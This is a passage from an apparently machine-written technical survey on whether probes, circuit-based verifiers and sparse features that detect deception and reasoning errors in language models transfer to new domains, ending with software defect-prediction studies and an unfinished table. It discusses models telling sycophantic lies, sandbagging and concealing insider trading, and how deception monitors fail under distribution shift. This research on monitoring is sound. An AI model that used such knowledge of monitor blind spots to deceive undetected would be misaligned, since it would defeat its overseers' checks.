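The expression $z/\sqrt{4+z^2}$ is also the correlation between the source probe's scores and the true labels. When the target's own probe is nearly perfect, its scores approximate the labels, so the weighted cosine and the AUROC both measure how well the source probe's scores match the labels. An $R^2$ of 0.98 is therefore expected and doesn't explain why a given probe transfers badly.

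The measure also cannot predict transfer to a domain without labels, because it requires a probe trained on labelled target examples, as well as the target's activations to compute $\Sigma$. Anyone who has these labels and activations can compute the AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues suggest that an unsupervised method might supply the target direction, but they leave this to future work.

The weighted cosine is clearly better than the ordinary cosine for comparing probes. Its $R^2$ was at least 0.93 in three models, at several layers, and on datasets about truth, gender and general language tasks, whereas the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.06. The weighted cosine fits less well when one class is rare. Its $R^2$ dropped to 0.84 in simulations where the share of positive cases ranged from 50% down to 0.4%. It was 0.79 when the target's direction was the difference between class averages,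 which is how Armstrong and colleagues computed theirs.

### A sum of specific directions

The jointly trained probe may have succeeded because the model has one signal for falsehood that appears in all ten datasets, or because the probe added up several unrelated signals.

Suppose that lies raise only $x_1$ in one domain, only $x_2$ in another and only $x_3$ in a third, and that in each domain the other two numbers barely vary. A probe with weights $(1, 1, 1)$ detects the lies in all three domains, even though the domains have nothing in common and a probe trained on one is useless in the others. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many such sums. Azizian and colleagues built a similar probe by adding the weights of their seven separately trained probes, and it did about as well as a probe trained on all seven tasks at once.

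Testing on a held-out domain could distinguish the explanations, because a sum of domain-specific directions would not be expected to work in a domain that contributed nothing to it. The researchers tested the ten-dataset probe only on new examples from its training domains. The evidence for a shared signal is much stronger for the five truth types, because each probe trained on a single type worked on types it had never seen. For sycophantic lies, the evidence so far shows only that a common rule can be fitted.

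### Removing directions one at a time

The researchers looked for general and specific directions more directly by erasing them. One of their methods, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a probe with weights $w$ and then removes the part of every activation that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\, w$$

A new probe trained on the altered activations has to use a direction perpendicular to $w$. Repeating the two steps produces a series of mutually perpendicular directions.

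The researchers first ran INLP on all the domains together. The best direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next few directions also did well in every domain. They removed these directions, then those shared by smaller groups of domains, and trained probes separately on what was left of each domain's activations. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but near chance in the others.

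This is good evidence that each dataset contains some information about its labels that the others lack. It is less certain that this information concerns truth. If Gemini's false logical statements tended to sound slightly odd, a direction that detected the oddness would remain after the procedure and look exactly like a specific truth direction. The researchers acknowledge that model-written statements may contain such features.

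Finding many directions doesn't by itself show that there are many kinds of truth or deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) ran INLP on a single dataset, in which models argued for right or wrong answers to exam questions. Accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds of removing directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and after nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. With so many redundant directions in one dataset, two probes could easily be perpendicular because they had learned different directions from the same set.

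The number of rounds also depends on the method. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear classifier from doing better than guessing. For a yes-or-no label, it removes a single direction. INLP needs many more rounds because it removes the direction that classifies best, which is usually not the one along which the class averages differ, so some of that difference remains.

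*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses LEACE to look for directions between fully general and fully task-specific. The researchers erased one of the five truth types at a time and retrained the probes on the altered activations. Detection of the erased type fell to chance. Probes for the remaining types still worked almost perfectly on their own data, but they now transferred to some of the other types and failed completely on others. Which types they transferred to depended on which type had been erased.

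The results fit several directions, each shared by some of the domains, better than one general direction. If all transfer had relied on a single direction, erasing it should have damaged transfer between every pair of types equally. A simple model of overlapping subspaces, fitted to all the transfer and erasure scores, assigned most of the capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains. That model treats a probe's performance as the sum of contributions from each shared subspace, which is a rough approximation.

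### Directions that detect but don't steer

To test whether these directions influence what the model writes, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations at layer 15. For 1,024 factual questions, they compared the log-probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name.

The specific directions improved this difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction worsened it by 0.07, because it made both answers more likely but increased the wrong one more. The specific direction for sycophancy worsened it even further. All the questions were factual, so the test favoured directions fitted to facts. The effects were also small.

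One proposed explanation is that the general direction is a sum of task-specific directions, and that only the task-specific ones affect the output. A monitor could still use such a sum, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to detect a new kind of deception.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

The gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods may come partly from post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into a chat assistant. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. Two Qwen models showed the same drop, but only with a much heavier penalty on large probe weights.

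The paper suggests this shift could explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence so far is only a correlation, and 0.74 would be a poor score for a monitor.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the attention heads (the units that make up each attention layer) most involved in sycophancy were also among those most involved in judging false statements. Sycophancy probes transferred to false statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Training two models to stop agreeing with mistaken users cut their sycophancy by 93% and 46%, but changed transfer by less than 0.03.

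Differences in labels may explain why some probes transferred better than others. Pandey's sycophancy probe uses activations from the end of the prompt, before the model replies, and its label is whether the user's claim is wrong. This is very close to whether a statement is false, so good transfer is unsurprising. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the label is whether the model's own reply abandoned its belief. This explanation is simpler than Pandey's, which is that earlier probes transferred badly because they fitted task-specific variation along with the shared signal. The probes that reached 0.83 to 0.85 were ordinary logistic regressions too.

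Both results can be right. A model may represent a user's mistake in much the same way as any other false statement, but represent its own decision to go along with the mistake quite differently. A monitor for dishonesty needs to detect that decision, because a probe for the user's mistakes would also flag conversations in which the model corrects them.

Pandey also found that agreement on matters of opinion involves many of the same heads but a nearly perpendicular direction. Two tasks can therefore share components without sharing a direction, and a probe can use only the direction.

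### Choosing what the probe may read

Restricting what a probe can read might help if an ordinary probe misses a signal that would transfer. Yoo and Skapars tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using Apollo's role-playing lies as the only source dataset. The three targets were a trader's report that may hide insider trading, the trader's later answer when asked to confirm that none took place, and sandbagging. An ordinary probe trained on role play had AUROCs of 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on them, respectively. The sandbagging result is poor, but other small-model probes trained on role play and tested on sandbagging had reversed the ranking, so details such as the layer and the scaling of the activations matter a good deal.

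Yoo and Skapars computed the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations and trained probes on each target using only those components. The probes scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the 100 components contained most of the information needed for these targets.

They then searched for each target's best subset. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, and stopped when the improvement fell to 0.001. The weights always came from role play, and they used the target labels only to choose which components the probe could use. On average, 8 to 15 components were enough.

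| | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary role-play probe | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the target | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Simpler ways of choosing components did not work reliably. The components with the most variance did much worse on the two harder targets. Those with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the ordinary probe, which suggests that the probe relies mainly on features specific to role play. Even the components that best separated the target's classes scored below chance on sandbagging. This can happen when a component separates the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions, so that weights learned from role play give it the wrong sign.

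To avoid using target labels, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. GPT-5-mini described how the two sets differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, which 19 components received in both runs. One of these contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. A component that contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status received a 3.

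Restricting the role-play probe to these 19 components closed the 78% and 25% of the gap mentioned earlier. The confirmation task provides little evidence about the method, because the ordinary probe already did well there.

The experiment used only one model and one source dataset, so it can show that ordinary training missed an available transferable rule in this case, but not how often that happens or whether a language model's ratings would help with another source. The result on sandbagging, the target least like role play, suggests that the ratings may help least when the target differs most from the source data, which is also when help is most needed.

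The chosen components also provide little support for one general deception signal. No component was in the label-chosen sets for all three targets. The sets for the report and the confirmation had no component in common, even though both targets come from the same insider-trading scenario. Five components appeared in two sets, but sets of these sizes drawn at random from 100 components would share about four. The search may have chosen arbitrarily among components with similar functions, which would hide some real overlap. If it didn't, each kind of deception needed its own set of components, and choosing that set well required labelled examples of that kind of deception.

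## Error signatures in circuits

A probe reads a model's activations but not the computation that produced them. Two errors could leave quite different activations and still come from the same kind of mistake, such as skipping part of a question, so a detector that examined the computation might work on tasks where a probe fails. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built such a detector for the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It worked well within a task but poorly across tasks, and they concluded that failures in different tasks are different patterns of computation.

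### Circuits, transcoders and attribution graphs

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation. Circuits are hard to find because a model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in its activations, so each number helps represent many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. It learns the features by trying to reconstruct the activation from them. A transcoder has the same design but learns to imitate an MLP, so it takes the MLP's input $x$ and tries to produce the MLP's output:

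$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest features and sets the rest to zero. In the transcoders that Zhao and colleagues trained, $x$ has 4,096 numbers, $f$ has 131,072 and $k$ is 128. A person or a language model can often label a feature, for example as "multiplication", by reading the text where it is most active.

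An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one from a copy of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. *circuit-tracer*, the software that Zhao's team used, adds error nodes for the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

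To compute the edges, the software holds the attention patterns and a few other nonlinear steps fixed at the values they had on that prompt. What remains is linear, so contributions simply add up. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; e_t^\top J\, d_s$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is the direction it writes to the residual stream, $J$ describes how the fixed parts of the model carry that direction to the target, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. If one source has an activation of 3 and $e_t^\top J d_s = 0.5$, it contributes 1.5. A second source with an activation of 2 and a value of −0.2 contributes −0.4, and the two together give the target 1.1.

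Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to one number rather than another.

### From a reasoning step to a score

Zhao and colleagues call their method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They gave the model three kinds of problem: true-or-false expressions with "and", "or" and "not"; arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers; and word problems from GSM8K. A larger Llama model judged every step of the written solutions. For the expressions, a program also checked whether the simplified expression still had the right value, and they kept only the steps on which both checks agreed. They dropped every step after the first wrong one, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

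CRV then has four stages:

1. It replaces each of the model's 32 MLPs with a transcoder.
2. It builds an attribution graph at the last token of a reasoning step, tracing influence back from up to ten likely next tokens and keeping at most 4,096 features.
3. It prunes the graph to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then reduces it to a short list of statistics. Global statistics include the number of active features and the probability of the top token. Node statistics include the average and maximum activation and the number of features in each layer. Topological statistics include density (the share of possible edges that exist) and the shortest path from an input token to the output.
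4. It passes these statistics to a gradient-boosted classifier, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects mistakes left by the earlier ones.

The classifier's inputs do not identify which features were active, so a graph dominated by a multiplication feature and one dominated by an addition feature could produce the same statistics.

The shape of the graph also contributes less to the classifier's performance than the other features do. On arithmetic, the full classifier had an AUROC of 0.925. Removing the topological statistics lowered it to 0.909, removing the global ones lowered it to 0.896, and removing the node statistics lowered it to 0.883. Some of the signal is present before the model writes the step. With graphs from the end of the previous step, the classifier scored 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.703 on GSM8K, where it scored 0.702 with the usual graphs. So on GSM8K,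 the classifier may mostly detect situations in which a mistake is likely.

### Transfer between the three tasks

The table gives the AUROC for every combination of training and test data, and the best simple baseline for each test set. For Boolean expressions, this baseline is the probability of the top token. For the other two, it is "energy", a confidence score that combines the logits of all possible tokens.

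| Test set | Best baseline | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.458 | 0.652 |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.696 | 0.925 | 0.551 | 0.905 |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.444 | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.706 |

CRV beats the baseline on every task it was trained on, but on only one of the six transfers to a new task, from arithmetic to Boolean expressions. Arithmetic and GSM8K transfer badly to each other even though both involve calculation, perhaps because a GSM8K step also counts as wrong if the model misreads the problem or picks the wrong operation.

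CRV also beat linear and small nonlinear probes, which scored between 0.53 and 0.56 on all three tasks, but these probes were weak baselines. They used activations averaged over a whole step, and for two of the tasks the best layer the researchers found was layer 0, which holds the token embeddings before the model has processed them. Other researchers' probes did well on arithmetic steps in GSM8K solutions, as an earlier section described.

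The Boolean results are uncertain because the model made so few mistakes. Only 0.2% of the 126,624 Boolean steps were wrong, and a fifth of the data went into the test set, so the test set had only about 50 errors to detect. With so few errors, an AUROC near 0.7 has a margin of error of roughly 0.08. The 0.028 gain in the one transfer that beat its baseline could easily be chance, and so could the apparent reversal at an AUROC of 0.458.

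Training on all three tasks nearly restored the score on arithmetic and slightly raised it on GSM8K, but the score on Boolean expressions reached only 0.652, compared with 0.759 for a classifier trained on Boolean expressions alone. Zhao and colleagues take the overall result to mean that the error patterns are distinct but compatible. The shortfall on Boolean expressions may reflect the mix of data, since arithmetic supplied about seven times as many errors. It is also smaller than the effect of changing the type of classifier. With the same statistics and only Boolean training data, logistic regression scored 0.764 and a random forest (another method based on decision trees) scored 0.617.

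The researchers did not train on two tasks and test on the third, so the pooled scores do not show how well CRV would do on a new task.

### One corrected expression

Zhao and colleagues tested whether these patterns cause errors by intervening in the model's computation. Given the expression (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied too early, getting 7 × 14 = 98 and 98 + 7 = 105. CRV flagged the multiplication. The classifier's most important statistics pointed to an unusually high activation in a late layer, which the researchers traced to a single last-layer feature associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to that point and set the feature to zero. The model then correctly computed 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147.

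This is good evidence that the feature helped cause this particular mistake. It is much weaker evidence about the classifier's statistics, such as density, path lengths and node counts. The researchers changed none of these directly, and they could all be side effects of errors. A feature in the last layer also acts almost directly on the choice of the next word, so suppressing it is close to lowering the probability of "multiply" by hand. Once the model could no longer multiply, the correct operation was the only one left in the expression.

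The second example in the paper needed the opposite correction. Given (−(5+(4\*9))), the model reached 41, then subtracted it from −1 to get −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made the model multiply 41 by −1 instead, giving −41. Multiplication was too strong in one error and too weak in the other, so the strength of that feature alone can't indicate an error. A detector would also need information about which operation the expression called for.

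Zhao and colleagues present the two corrections as a proof of concept. A stronger test would suppress the most suspicious feature in several hundred flagged steps, count how many the model then gets right, and compare the result with that of suppressing other equally active features. It would also do the same to correct steps and count how many become wrong.

### Different computations or different graph sizes

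Poor transfer could mean that each task has its own kind of faulty computation. But it could also occur if the same fault appeared in graphs of different sizes, because many of CRV's statistics are raw counts.

Suppose a mistake raises the number of active features by 10% in every task. Correct arithmetic steps have 1,000 active features and wrong ones have 1,100, while for word problems the numbers are 2,000 and 2,200. A decision tree trained on arithmetic would split the data at about 1,050. Every word-problem step is above that threshold, so all of them would get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5, even though errors raise the count by the same percentage in both tasks. A linear classifier would do better in this example because it would still give higher scores to higher counts.

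The total number of active features probably depends mostly on text length. Each transcoder keeps at most 128 features per token, so 32 layers produce at most 4,096, and the total grows with each token. This total is one of five statistics that Zhao and colleagues highlight as clearly different between right and wrong steps on GSM8K. Later steps come after more text and may also be harder, so the classifier could be using length as a shortcut.

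The success of pooled training is inconclusive because decision trees can use graph size to separate steps by task, then apply a different rule to each task. It is less informative than the success of the jointly trained linear probes in earlier sections, which had to use one set of weights for all tasks.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, provide a partial test by changing the form of a task while keeping its logic. They asked Gemma-2-2B to solve the same programming problems in Python, Java and C++, built an attribution graph for each line of code, and trained much the same kind of classifier to find wrong lines. The AUROCs were:

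| Test language | Best baseline | Trained on Python | Trained on Java | Trained on C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.514 | 0.799 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Java | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.681 | 0.587 |
| C++ | 0.591 | 0.571 | 0.593 | 0.722 |

These classifiers lost most of their advantage when transferred between languages, even though the problems are the same in all three. They should have transferred well if transfer failed only because different tasks need different computations. The model may use different circuits for each language, but a classifier that depends on the size and layout of the graph would also be expected to transfer poorly. He and colleagues emphasise that every transfer beat the probability of the top token, and they infer that there are universal signs of error. But against the best baseline for each language, the Java classifier only tied on C++ and the Python one did worse.

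The labels in this study make it even easier for the classifier to use length as a shortcut. Once a line violates the problem's requirements, every later line is labelled wrong too. Later lines are therefore labelled wrong more often, and they also follow more text. The classifier's AUROC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs got longer, which He and colleagues attribute to richer internal activity. A baseline that used only the line number would show how much of this rise comes from position.

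The simplest check for CRV would be to rescale each statistic within its own task, which requires no labels from the new task, and repeat the transfer tests. Another would be to compare only steps that follow equally long texts. Transfer scores for logistic regression would also be informative, since it did about as well as the decision trees within each task, but the paper reports transfer only for the trees.

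Tasks may share some error signatures. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compares 500 right and 500 wrong answers per dataset to questions with supplied documents, and finds that right answers have deeper graphs that draw more evenly on the evidence. This difference in averages may be too small to classify individual answers. *TDGNet* (2026) builds its graphs from attention in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several rounds. When moved between datasets, its detector scored between 0.55 and 0.62 in the reported examples. That was 0.08 better on average than a method based on linear directions, but still too weak for a monitor.

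Errors within one task can also have different causes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traces a failure on a mathematics problem in which the wrong token got most of its support from the marker that opens the text and from built-in biases, and very little from the reasoning in the prompt. This cause is very different from an overactive multiplication feature. A task may therefore have more than one error signature, but CRV's results can't show how many signatures there are because they cover only one 8-billion-parameter model and three datasets.

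CRV would be hard to use as a monitor even if it transferred well, because building a graph for every reasoning step takes orders of magnitude more computation than running a probe. Zhao and colleagues present it as a research tool.

### Sparse features under shift

CRV discards the features' identities, which might be the part that transfers. A feature that represents a single concept should, in principle, be less tied to the training data than a direction that a probe builds from thousands of numbers.

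Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B. For each of 113 classification tasks, they picked the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on only those features. For eight tasks, they also changed the test inputs, for example by translating them, altering the spelling of names or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary probes on raw activations usually generalized better to the changed inputs than the probes on autoencoder features.

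A single feature, which a language model had labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations it scored 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The feature detected the right thing, so it wasn't a shortcut in the usual sense, but it was narrower than its label. Some other features in the sparse probes did look irrelevant. Keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on a test of logical entailment, far less than it had dropped when the inputs changed.

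None of the eight tasks involved deception. Moustafa and colleagues studied deception in Gemma-2-27B, comparing raw activations with sparse features from the same layer. They trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. Logistic probes averaged 0.50 on raw activations and 0.48 on sparse features. Probes trained separately on each kind of lie, using activations after a follow-up question, averaged 0.77 on both. The sparse features kept nearly all of the useful information but did not make it easier to find a rule that transfers.

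Better autoencoders may help. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that the usual training method encourages autoencoders to learn their own shortcuts. Adding a masking step to training substantially improved the performance of sparse probes on unfamiliar data, but probes on raw activations still performed better.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that raw activations have a related weakness when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. A model with more concepts than dimensions has to let their directions overlap. Suppose that lying raises one number in the activation by 1 and fiction lowers it by 2. If the training data contain lies and honest fiction but no lies within fiction, a probe can identify lies by checking whether that number is positive. A lie within a story then gives −1, so the probe classifies it as honest. The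 paper finds that sparse autoencoders also fail on new combinations. It recommends sparse coding, which runs a separate search on each input to find the few concepts that best explain its activation. In a two-dimensional example, this method recovers the concepts where an autoencoder does not.

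## What cross-project defect prediction found

By 2009, long before anyone trained deception probes, software engineers had run hundreds of transfer tests, and most of the transfers failed. Later studies proposed remedies but disagree about how well those remedies work.

### 622 transfers between projects

*Cross-project defect prediction*, by Thomas Zimmermann, describes a 2009 experiment in which five researchers trained defect predictors on one program and tested them on another. They did this for 622 combinations of 28 datasets from 12 systems, including Microsoft products such as Internet Explorer and SQL Server and open-source programs such as Firefox, Eclipse and Tomcat. The predictors used measures relative to a program's size, such as the share of lines that developers had changed and the number of bugs per line found before release.

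A transfer counted as a success if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. Precision is the share of flagged parts that really contain bugs, and accuracy is the share of all parts that the predictor classifies correctly. Only 21 of the 622 transfers (3.4%) succeeded. But this standard is strict even for predictors trained and tested on the same project. Of the six kinds that Zimmermann lists, only two had both precision and recall above 0.75. Some of the 601 failures may therefore reflect how hard bugs are to predict in general.

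Transfer sometimes worked in only one direction. A predictor trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective parts of Internet Explorer, with a precision of 0.76, but one trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of the defective parts of Firefox, with a precision of 0.54. The second predictor evidently flagged very little of Firefox, so a lower threshold might have helped, but precision and recall at a single threshold can't show whether it tended to rank defective parts above the others.

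The researchers found little evidence that a model trained on one project predicts defects well in a similar project. They ran 375 statistical tests on traits of the paired projects, correcting for the number of tests. When both projects had the same purpose (two browsers, for example), accuracy was higher but precision and recall were not. The number of developers made no difference. When both teams reviewed each other's code, or both wrote in C or C++, precision and recall were higher but accuracy was lower.

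When the two projects differed in any of eight traits, including programming language and whether the project was open source, recall tended to be higher and accuracy lower. A predictor that flags more code would produce this pattern when bugs are uncommon, because it would find more bugs but also raise more false alarms. These traits may therefore mostly indicate how much code a borrowed predictor will flag, rather than how well it can tell buggy code from clean code.

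The researchers also combined the traits in decision trees to help a team choose a project to borrow from. Recall in the best branch was 0.728, below the 0.75 required to count as a success.

### Combining the studies

Other researchers soon reported that cross-project prediction could match or beat within-project prediction. Hosseini, Turhan and Gunarathna tried to settle the disagreement in *A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-analysis on Cross Project Defect Prediction* (2017). They found 46 studies, judged 30 of them sound enough to use, and combined the results of those that had tested both kinds of prediction.

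The table gives the difference between the average cross-project and within-project scores in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A negative number means that within-project prediction scored higher. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Measure | Combined by study | Combined by dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | −0.56 (−0.77 to −0.36) | −1.13 (−1.54 to −0.71) |
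| Recall | +0.27 (−0.35 to +0.88) | +0.25 (+0.04 to +0.46) |
| F-measure | −0.01 (−1.07 to +1.06) | −0.69 (−0.98 to −0.41) |

Cross-project predictors are clearly less precise than within-project ones, and they may find slightly more of the bugs. For the F-measure, the result depends on how the data are combined. When combined by study, they show no difference on average, but the interval is too wide to support a conclusion, and one study with a large result in favour of cross-project prediction raised the average. When combined by dataset, they clearly favour within-project prediction. Only four studies reported AUROC in a usable form. Their average favoured within-project prediction by 0.58 standard deviations, with an interval that just includes zero.

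The true gap is probably larger. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the cross-project results include researchers' best methods, while the within-project results mostly come from simple models used as a benchmark.

A cross-project predictor can be worth using even if one trained on the project's own data would be better. Hosseini and colleagues cite work in which data from different industries, such as aerospace, helped predict bugs in software for telecommunications and household appliances. One of these projects reported 72% less inspection effort.

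### Twenty-four methods on the same data

Most of the proposed remedies had been tested only on data that their inventors selected. Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017), in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, reimplemented 24 of them and ran each on 86 software releases from five collections. For each release, they trained on data from the same collection, excluding every version of the target project.

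The study included some deliberately simple baselines. One pools all the training data without adjusting it, another flags all code as defective, and a third guesses at random. For comparison, the study also included predictors trained within each release by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. Cross-validation makes within-project prediction look better than it would be in practice, where only older versions have labels.

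The first version of the ranking contained a mistake. Yuming Zhou of Nanjing University noticed that within-project prediction ranked below the top method despite having a higher AUROC on all three programs in one collection. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski, 2017) traced this to a statistics package that returned a different quantity from the one they expected. The error shrank the differences between methods, so many unequal methods tied for first place.

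In the corrected benchmark, the top-ranked method is still the one Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu proposed in 2009, which standardises the data by taking logarithms of the metrics and aligning their medians across projects. But within-project prediction rose from the lower middle of the ranking to a close second, and 17 of the 24 methods now rank below pooling all the data unchanged, with only six above it. Another method that standardises the data, by Watanabe and colleagues, fell far down the ranking. The results therefore support Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's way of standardising, but not standardisation in general.

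The overall ranking combines four measures and hides some large gaps. These are the average AUROCs on three of the five collections:

| Collection | Within-project | Standardised cross-project | Pooled, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEEEM | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NetGene | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ReLink | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Within-project prediction has the best AUROC on all three collections shown, and on ReLink the standardised method does worse than plain pooling. On all four measures combined, the standardised method ranks higher on AEEEM, but within-project prediction ranks higher on the other two and on the average of the three. The standardised method's narrow overall lead must therefore come from the two collections not shown, the NASA collection and one by Jureczko and Madeyski. Hosseini and colleagues single out the same two as unusually favourable to cross-project prediction,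 so a different selection of data could easily have produced a different winner.

Herbold and colleagues also applied the 0.75 criterion from 2009, and the correction doesn't affect these results. Leaving out the simplest baselines and within-project prediction, 0.73% of the results met the criterion. The original figure was 3.4%, but the data and features were different, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the methods had got worse. Cross-project methods met the criterion on only 10 of the 86 releases, nine of which had fewer than 100 pieces of code to classify. The most successful methods met it on four releases each. Flagging everything also met it on four, since this works whenever at least three quarters of the code is buggy. Even within-project prediction met it on only 13 releases.

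A single measure can mislead. On the Jureczko data, one method had an AUROC of 0.74, among the best, but an F-measure of 0.08. It ranked the code well but flagged almost none of it as defective, much like the mass-mean probe in the first section that detected no lies at its default threshold. The choice of test projects also affects the scores. The average F-measure over all methods was 0.36 on ten hand-picked releases that earlier studies had used, compared with 0.32 on the full Jureczko data.

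In *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey?* (2018), Zhou and colleagues found that ranking modules by size alone was as good as, or better than, most published cross-project methods. This baseline needs no training or labels, and it works because larger modules have more room for bugs. A sophisticated method that can't beat it may have learned little more than module size.

### Results that depend on the date

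Ordinary cross-validation ignores time, so a predictor may be trained on a program released in 2010 and tested on one from 2009. Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019) prevented this in *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models* by sorting open-source releases from 1999 to 2009 into half-year periods, then training only on earlier periods and testing only on later ones. They left a one-period gap between training and testing because people need time to find and fix the bugs that supply the labels.

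Scores varied noticeably with the time period. When the training and test periods were equally long, the five methods had average F-measures of 0.36 to 0.49, with standard deviations of 0.070 to 0.091. AUROC varied about half as much or less, with standard deviations of 0.021 to 0.046.

A base-rate shift would produce this difference, because precision depends on how common bugs are and AUROC does not. The base rate changed sharply in some projects. In Xerces, a library for reading XML files, 15% of the classes in version 1.3 had recorded bugs. In version 1.4, four months later, 74% did. Xalan, a related project, went from 15% to 99% in three years. Some of this may come from how thoroughly people reported bugs, but the shifts would still cause problems for a predictor with a fixed threshold.

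The ranking of the methods also changed. The standardised method that leads the benchmark came last of the five on F-measure and AUROC. A method by Nam and Kim came first. It uses no bug labels and instead looks for code with many metrics above their medians. Bangash and colleagues had included it because it ranked lowest of the five in the benchmark.

Besides time, the choice of classifier may explain this reversal. Bangash and colleagues used decision trees because the benchmark had originally ranked them best for the methods in question. In the corrected ranking, the standardised method works best with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. On the Jureczko data, it had an AUROC of 0.58 with decision trees and 0.73 with naive Bayes. The benchmark's statistical mistake may therefore have made the leading method perform worse in Bangash and colleagues' study.

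### Code models in 2025 and 2026

Newer predictors use language models trained on code to analyze the source code itself instead of a list of metrics. *From Illusion to Insight* (Hesamolhokama, Rohani and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported progress is an illusion. Researchers usually train on one version of a program and test on the next. Most files, often more than 80%, exist in both versions, and most of those keep the same label. A predictor can therefore score well by memorizing which files were buggy.

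Suppose a program has 1,000 files and 950 of them keep their label in the next version. Copying the old labels is 95% accurate but misses every file that has just become buggy, which is the kind developers most want to find. Hesamolhokama and colleagues report that conventional models fail on these files. They propose having several language-model agents debate whether a change introduced or fixed a bug. This system handles such files better, but it needs each file's previous label, so it can't help a project with no history.

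This makes within-project scores a less reliable standard for judging cross-project predictors. A predictor trained on other projects can't benefit from memorizing the target's files, so part of its disadvantage in such comparisons comes from an inflated within-project score.

Rao and Chimalakonda (2026) studied a related task, bug localisation, in which a model ranks a project's source files by how likely they are to contain the bug described in a report. Earlier studies had compared transfer with a model trained on most of the target project's own bug reports, which a new project doesn't have. Rao and Chimalakonda asked whether data from other projects help a project that has only a few labels.

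The experiments tested three different models on 63 ordered pairs of projects, drawn from 13 Python projects. BLAZE compares a bug report with code using a frozen language model already trained on code, and only small added parts are trained for the task. TRANP-CNN is a convolutional network that learns its representation from scratch. COOBA represents the code's structure as a graph and is trained to learn features that don't reveal which project they came from. All three models reordered the same 300 candidate files.

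The main score is the mean reciprocal rank. A correct file in first place earns 1, in second place 1/2, in fifth place 1/5, and the score is the average over all bug reports.

| Training data | BLAZE | TRANP-CNN | COOBA |
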